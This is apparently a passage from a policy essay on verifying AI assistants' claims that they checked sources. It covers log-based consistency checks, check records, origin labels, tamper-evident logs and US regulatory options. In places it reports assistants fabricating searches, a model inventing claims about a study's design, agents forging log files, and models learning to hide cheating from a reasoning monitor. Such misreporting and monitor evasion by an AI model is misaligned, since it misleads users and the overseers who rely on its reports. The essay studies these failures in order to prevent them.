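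As models become more honest, most flags will be wrong unless the check improves too. A developer could reduce the harm from wrong flags by using each flag to trigger a review of the log instead of showing it to the user. If the log showed that the assistant had searched, the original sentence could stay.

Comparing a claim with the log takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Judging whether the returned content supports the claim can be much more expensive. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* reports a cost of $0.21 per run. At that price, a developer checking 50,000 claims a day would pay $10,500 a day. The developer might run this check only on claims about health, safety and money.

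The rule also has a large loophole, because it covers only express claims of checking. A developer could train its assistant to drop "I checked" and say only "It has not been recalled," which leaves readers with much the same impression but gives the software no express claim to extract. To close part of this loophole, the software could treat a footnote-style link as a claim to have opened the page, and the developer could require a lookup for certain questions, such as those about recalls. An assistant could still satisfy the rule with a cursory search or by opening one page of a long file. Outsiders could not detect any of this without the log, so they would need the developer to publish its error rates or let an auditor examine a random sample.

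### A check record beside the answer

A *check record* would show the user a short account of what the assistant opened, ran or looked up. Software would have to write it directly from the log, because a model could invent the record as easily as the answer. For the car seat, it might read:

| Variant | Check record |
|---|---|
| A: "I checked the recall database" | "No recall search for this answer" |
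| B: "It has not been recalled" | "No recall search for this answer" |
| C: The same, with an unopened link | "The assistant did not open the linked page" |
| D: "None found" | "Searched for the model number you typed. No match. Data last updated 11 months ago" |
| E: "I have not looked this up" | "No recall search for this answer" |

With variant A, the developer would also have to correct the answer. The record is most useful for variants B and D, where the parent could otherwise mistake a guess or an outdated search for a current search.

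Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, distinguishes a citation, which a model can simply assert, from a receipt, which another person can check against a stored file. Sánchez adds that readers must be able to open the cited document and run the software that produced the receipt. A link to a public recall database would let the parent repeat the search, but they would still have to trust the company's account of what the assistant did.

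In an audit Sánchez published in September 2026, six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each answered 41 questions about invented financial documents three times. Given only the relevant documents, they got 82.9% to 89.4% right. When Sánchez mixed in irrelevant documents, they got 67.5% to 80.5% right. With those documents included, 167 wrong answers came with a confidence score, and 120 of those scores were at least 80 out of 100.

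That is 72%, but the scoring software had rejected some correct answers because of their wording. A provisional rescoring lowered the share to about 50%. The audit still shows that a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for evidence. It did not test whether receipts make answers more accurate or help readers judge them.

Sánchez also reports that Fable 5, while helping to write the paper, produced accurate tables from the result files and, in the same confident tone, made three unsupported claims about the study's design. A single record for the whole answer would have shown that the model opened the result files, which could have made the invented claims more believable. The record therefore needs to link each check to the statement it supports.

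A developer could also pad the record with irrelevant searches to make an answer look thorough. In Sánchez's audit, every model made 1.6 to 3.2 times as many tool calls when irrelevant documents were present, and answered less accurately. A long record may mean only that the information was hard to find.

These disclosures require little computing time. Hu and colleagues' software took about two milliseconds per run to save, verify and reload its records. The screen space that disclosures take up is a bigger drawback, especially on a phone.

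### Labels for retrieved, computed and recalled statements

Developers could also label each statement by its origin. In an answer about the car seat, "The recall covers seats made in May" would be labeled *retrieved*, "Yours is four months older" would be *computed*, and "Recalls often cover only certain production dates" would be *recalled* from training.

Basu's system uses finer categories, including inferences and claims that a search found nothing. The model labels its own statements, and software compares the labels with the receipts. Between 85% and 92% of responses included the labels, depending on the model, and the software treated the rest as having no evidence. The system is weakest when the model presents an inference as tool output. It caught 82% of these cases, and Basu acknowledges that a consistently dishonest model could label everything as tool output.

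A company can check "retrieved" and "computed" against its log, but it usually can't trace a recalled statement to any source. Recalled statements can still be correct. In Basu's benchmark, 71.2% of claims without tool evidence were correct, compared with 98.7% of claims the system rated fully verified.

Basu did not test the labels on users, who may misread them, as some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees misread confidence labels. People could take "retrieved" to mean "true", even if the statement came from an unreliable website. A label such as "From the manufacturer's recall page, opened today" would be clearer but would add clutter.

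### Reports of failed and empty lookups

Developers could require assistants to report any lookup that failed, returned nothing or returned old data. The status line that Sethi and colleagues added to their prompt is a simple version of this. It reduced false reports and made the remaining ones easy for software to find. At least 99.7% of the responses marked "FAILED" were honest, whereas 46% to 49% of those that omitted the line were fabrications. A developer could therefore hold back any answer without a status line.

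The line does not guarantee that the rest of the answer is honest. In some responses, a correct "FAILED" preceded a false explanation of the failure. Software could avoid this by generating the notice directly from the log.

Developers could also help the model recognize failures. Sethi and colleagues propose converting silent failures into explicit errors before the model sees them, since models reported explicit errors almost perfectly. If the parent mistyped the model number, the recall tool could return "no such model" instead of an empty list. The assistant could then ask the parent to check the number against the label on the seat, which the parent can do without access to the log.

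Coding agents may try a command several times before it works, so reporting every failure would overwhelm their users. Disclosures should cover only failures that leave part of the request unchecked. A developer could still evade the requirement by letting its assistant skip difficult lookups, because a lookup that was never attempted would not be reported as a failure. The rule would need to treat skipped lookups as failed ones when the product promises to look up the answer.

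### Keeping logs for disputes and audits

Each of these disclosures depends on a log that the company could delete or alter. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a way to detect alterations without publishing the log. Agent frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Vercel already let a business attach software that records each tool call, its inputs and its reported result. The business stores these records privately and calculates a *hash* from them, a short code that would come out different if anyone edited them.

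At intervals, the system creates a checkpoint containing the session's identifier, the number of records so far and a hash of those records. The user can file a signed checkpoint. In a dispute, an adjudicator recalculates the hash from the log the company supplies. If it doesn't match the hash in the checkpoint, someone has changed the log. A parent could therefore challenge an altered log without ever having had a copy of it.

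A hash cannot show that the original record was accurate. Hu and colleagues assume that the recording software is trustworthy, and Maxwell notes that a tool which wrongly reports success will produce a valid receipt for something that never happened. Agents have forged log files, so the model must not have access to the recording software or its signing key. Maxwell's system therefore keeps both in a separate program.

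The company could also keep logs for only a few days, but a parent may not discover that a seat was under recall until months after asking about it. The company could delete most of the conversation sooner and keep only the answer's verification claims and the matching log entries, which would reduce both the privacy risk and the amount of data stored.

### Why written reasoning cannot replace a log

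The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is no better evidence of what the assistant did than the answer itself, because the model generates both the same way. If a company offered that reasoning as evidence, the sentence "I will now search the recall database" would be no better evidence of a search than the same sentence in the answer.

The reasoning may not match the answer. In one example from *Why Didn't It Check?*, the model was told that a missing entry was unknown, not false. It first wrote that a missing entry could change whether a second candidate qualified. It then ruled that candidate out because it could not confirm the entry, and presented the other candidate as established. Someone who read only the first step would think the model had followed the rule.

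Relying on reasoning as the official record could also make it less informative. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* cites research in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide evidence of cheating. The reasoning may still help an investigator work out why an assistant skipped a search, which the log often can't explain. But the investigator needs the log to establish whether the search ran, as FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson implied when he praised audit trails.

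### Practical objections

An assistant can satisfy the consistency rule with a poor check. It might search an unofficial website, or read only one page of a long recall notice, and its claim to have checked would still match the log. A check record reduces this problem by showing the source, its date and how much the assistant read, as in "opened 12 of 60 files". Someone still has to judge whether that was enough for the task.

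Users may ignore whatever the developer displays, as participants in Ding and colleagues' study usually ignored citations. This is a strong objection to records and labels but a weak one to correcting the answer itself, which users read anyway. Developers should therefore put the most important information in the answer and make the details available to those who want them.

Logs can contain medical questions, private messages and business documents. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a complete raw transcript is "neither necessary nor always safe". An auditor checking whether a recall search ran needs the tool's name, the time, the product's model number and the result, but not the rest of the conversation. Hashing short entries gives little privacy, since anyone could hash every known model number and look for a match. Developers would still need access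 controls and deletion dates.

The developer of a model often doesn't control what users see. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, adjust or restrict Claude's default behavior within Anthropic's policies. A car seat retailer could receive a record of what was checked with every answer and hide it from users. If the retailer runs the recall tool on its own computers, it may also hold the only complete record of what the tool did. The business that runs the tool and presents the answer should therefore have the duty to keep and display the record. The developer could supply a standard format for the record and require operators to use it as part of the policies they must accept.

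Cost is a limited objection to these disclosures because some are inexpensive. Maxwell's software is free and needs no specialized graphics chip, and a status line needs only one instruction. Random audits and a second model to judge each claim would be a heavier burden, but lawmakers could require them only of large providers. A small developer that can afford none of this can still instruct its assistant not to claim that it has checked anything, although it would have to test whether the assistant complied.

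### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

A law that required check records would compel companies to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add that they might still owe court costs. The Court allowed states to require this kind of factual disclosure if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

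The Court limited that principle in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. The Court declined to apply *Zauderer* because the notice did not concern the centers' own services and abortion was a controversial subject. Sayyed concludes from the two cases that the FTC may have difficulty requiring anything beyond a factual description of an AI system's objectives and limitations.

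The notice "No recall search for this answer" fits within these limits because anyone with the log can confirm it. "Unreliable", one of the five ratings in Basu's system, would be harder to defend because it is a judgment about the answer. A company could also argue that *Zauderer* concerns advertising and does not apply to the answers, or that a notice under every answer is unduly burdensome. Limiting the requirement to answers that state or imply a check would help counter the argument about burden.

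This objection is weaker against the consistency rule because the rule prohibits a false statement without requiring a new one. The company can comply by leaving out "I checked". A duty to keep logs is also easier to defend, since the company doesn't have to tell the public anything.

### Mandate, safe harbor or individual cases

A mandate would reach developers that would never disclose anything voluntarily, and it could give every check record the same format. Either a legislature or the FTC could impose one. According to Sayyed, a binding FTC rule would need the slower procedure in the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975. That procedure requires the agency to have reason to believe that a deceptive practice is prevalent. Prevalence would be hard to establish now, because the published tests do not measure how often ordinary users receive unsupported verification claims. A detailed mandate could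 also lock in a format that users ignore.

A *safe harbor* would protect companies that met certain conditions. Sayyed suggests that limiting a safe harbor to accurate, factual disclosure would avoid the constitutional problem in the FTC's proposal. For verification claims, the conditions could include running a consistency check, keeping logs, measuring what the check misses and notifying users when the company finds a false claim. In the example above, the safe harbor would protect the company for the 500 claims its check missed, but not if the company had switched the check off to save money.

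This approach would reward testing instead of discouraging it. The main danger is that the standard would be too low, so a developer could keep the protection with a check that caught very little. An FTC safe harbor also would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing under state laws unless Congress overrode those laws.

Case-by-case enforcement needs no new law. The FTC could begin with express claims such as "I checked the recall database", and its orders could require the company to adopt a consistency check and keep its logs. But each order binds only one company, and a settlement gives other developers little guidance on implied claims. Investigators in early cases could still obtain the logs and error rates that the FTC would need to justify a rule or set a sensible standard for a safe harbor.
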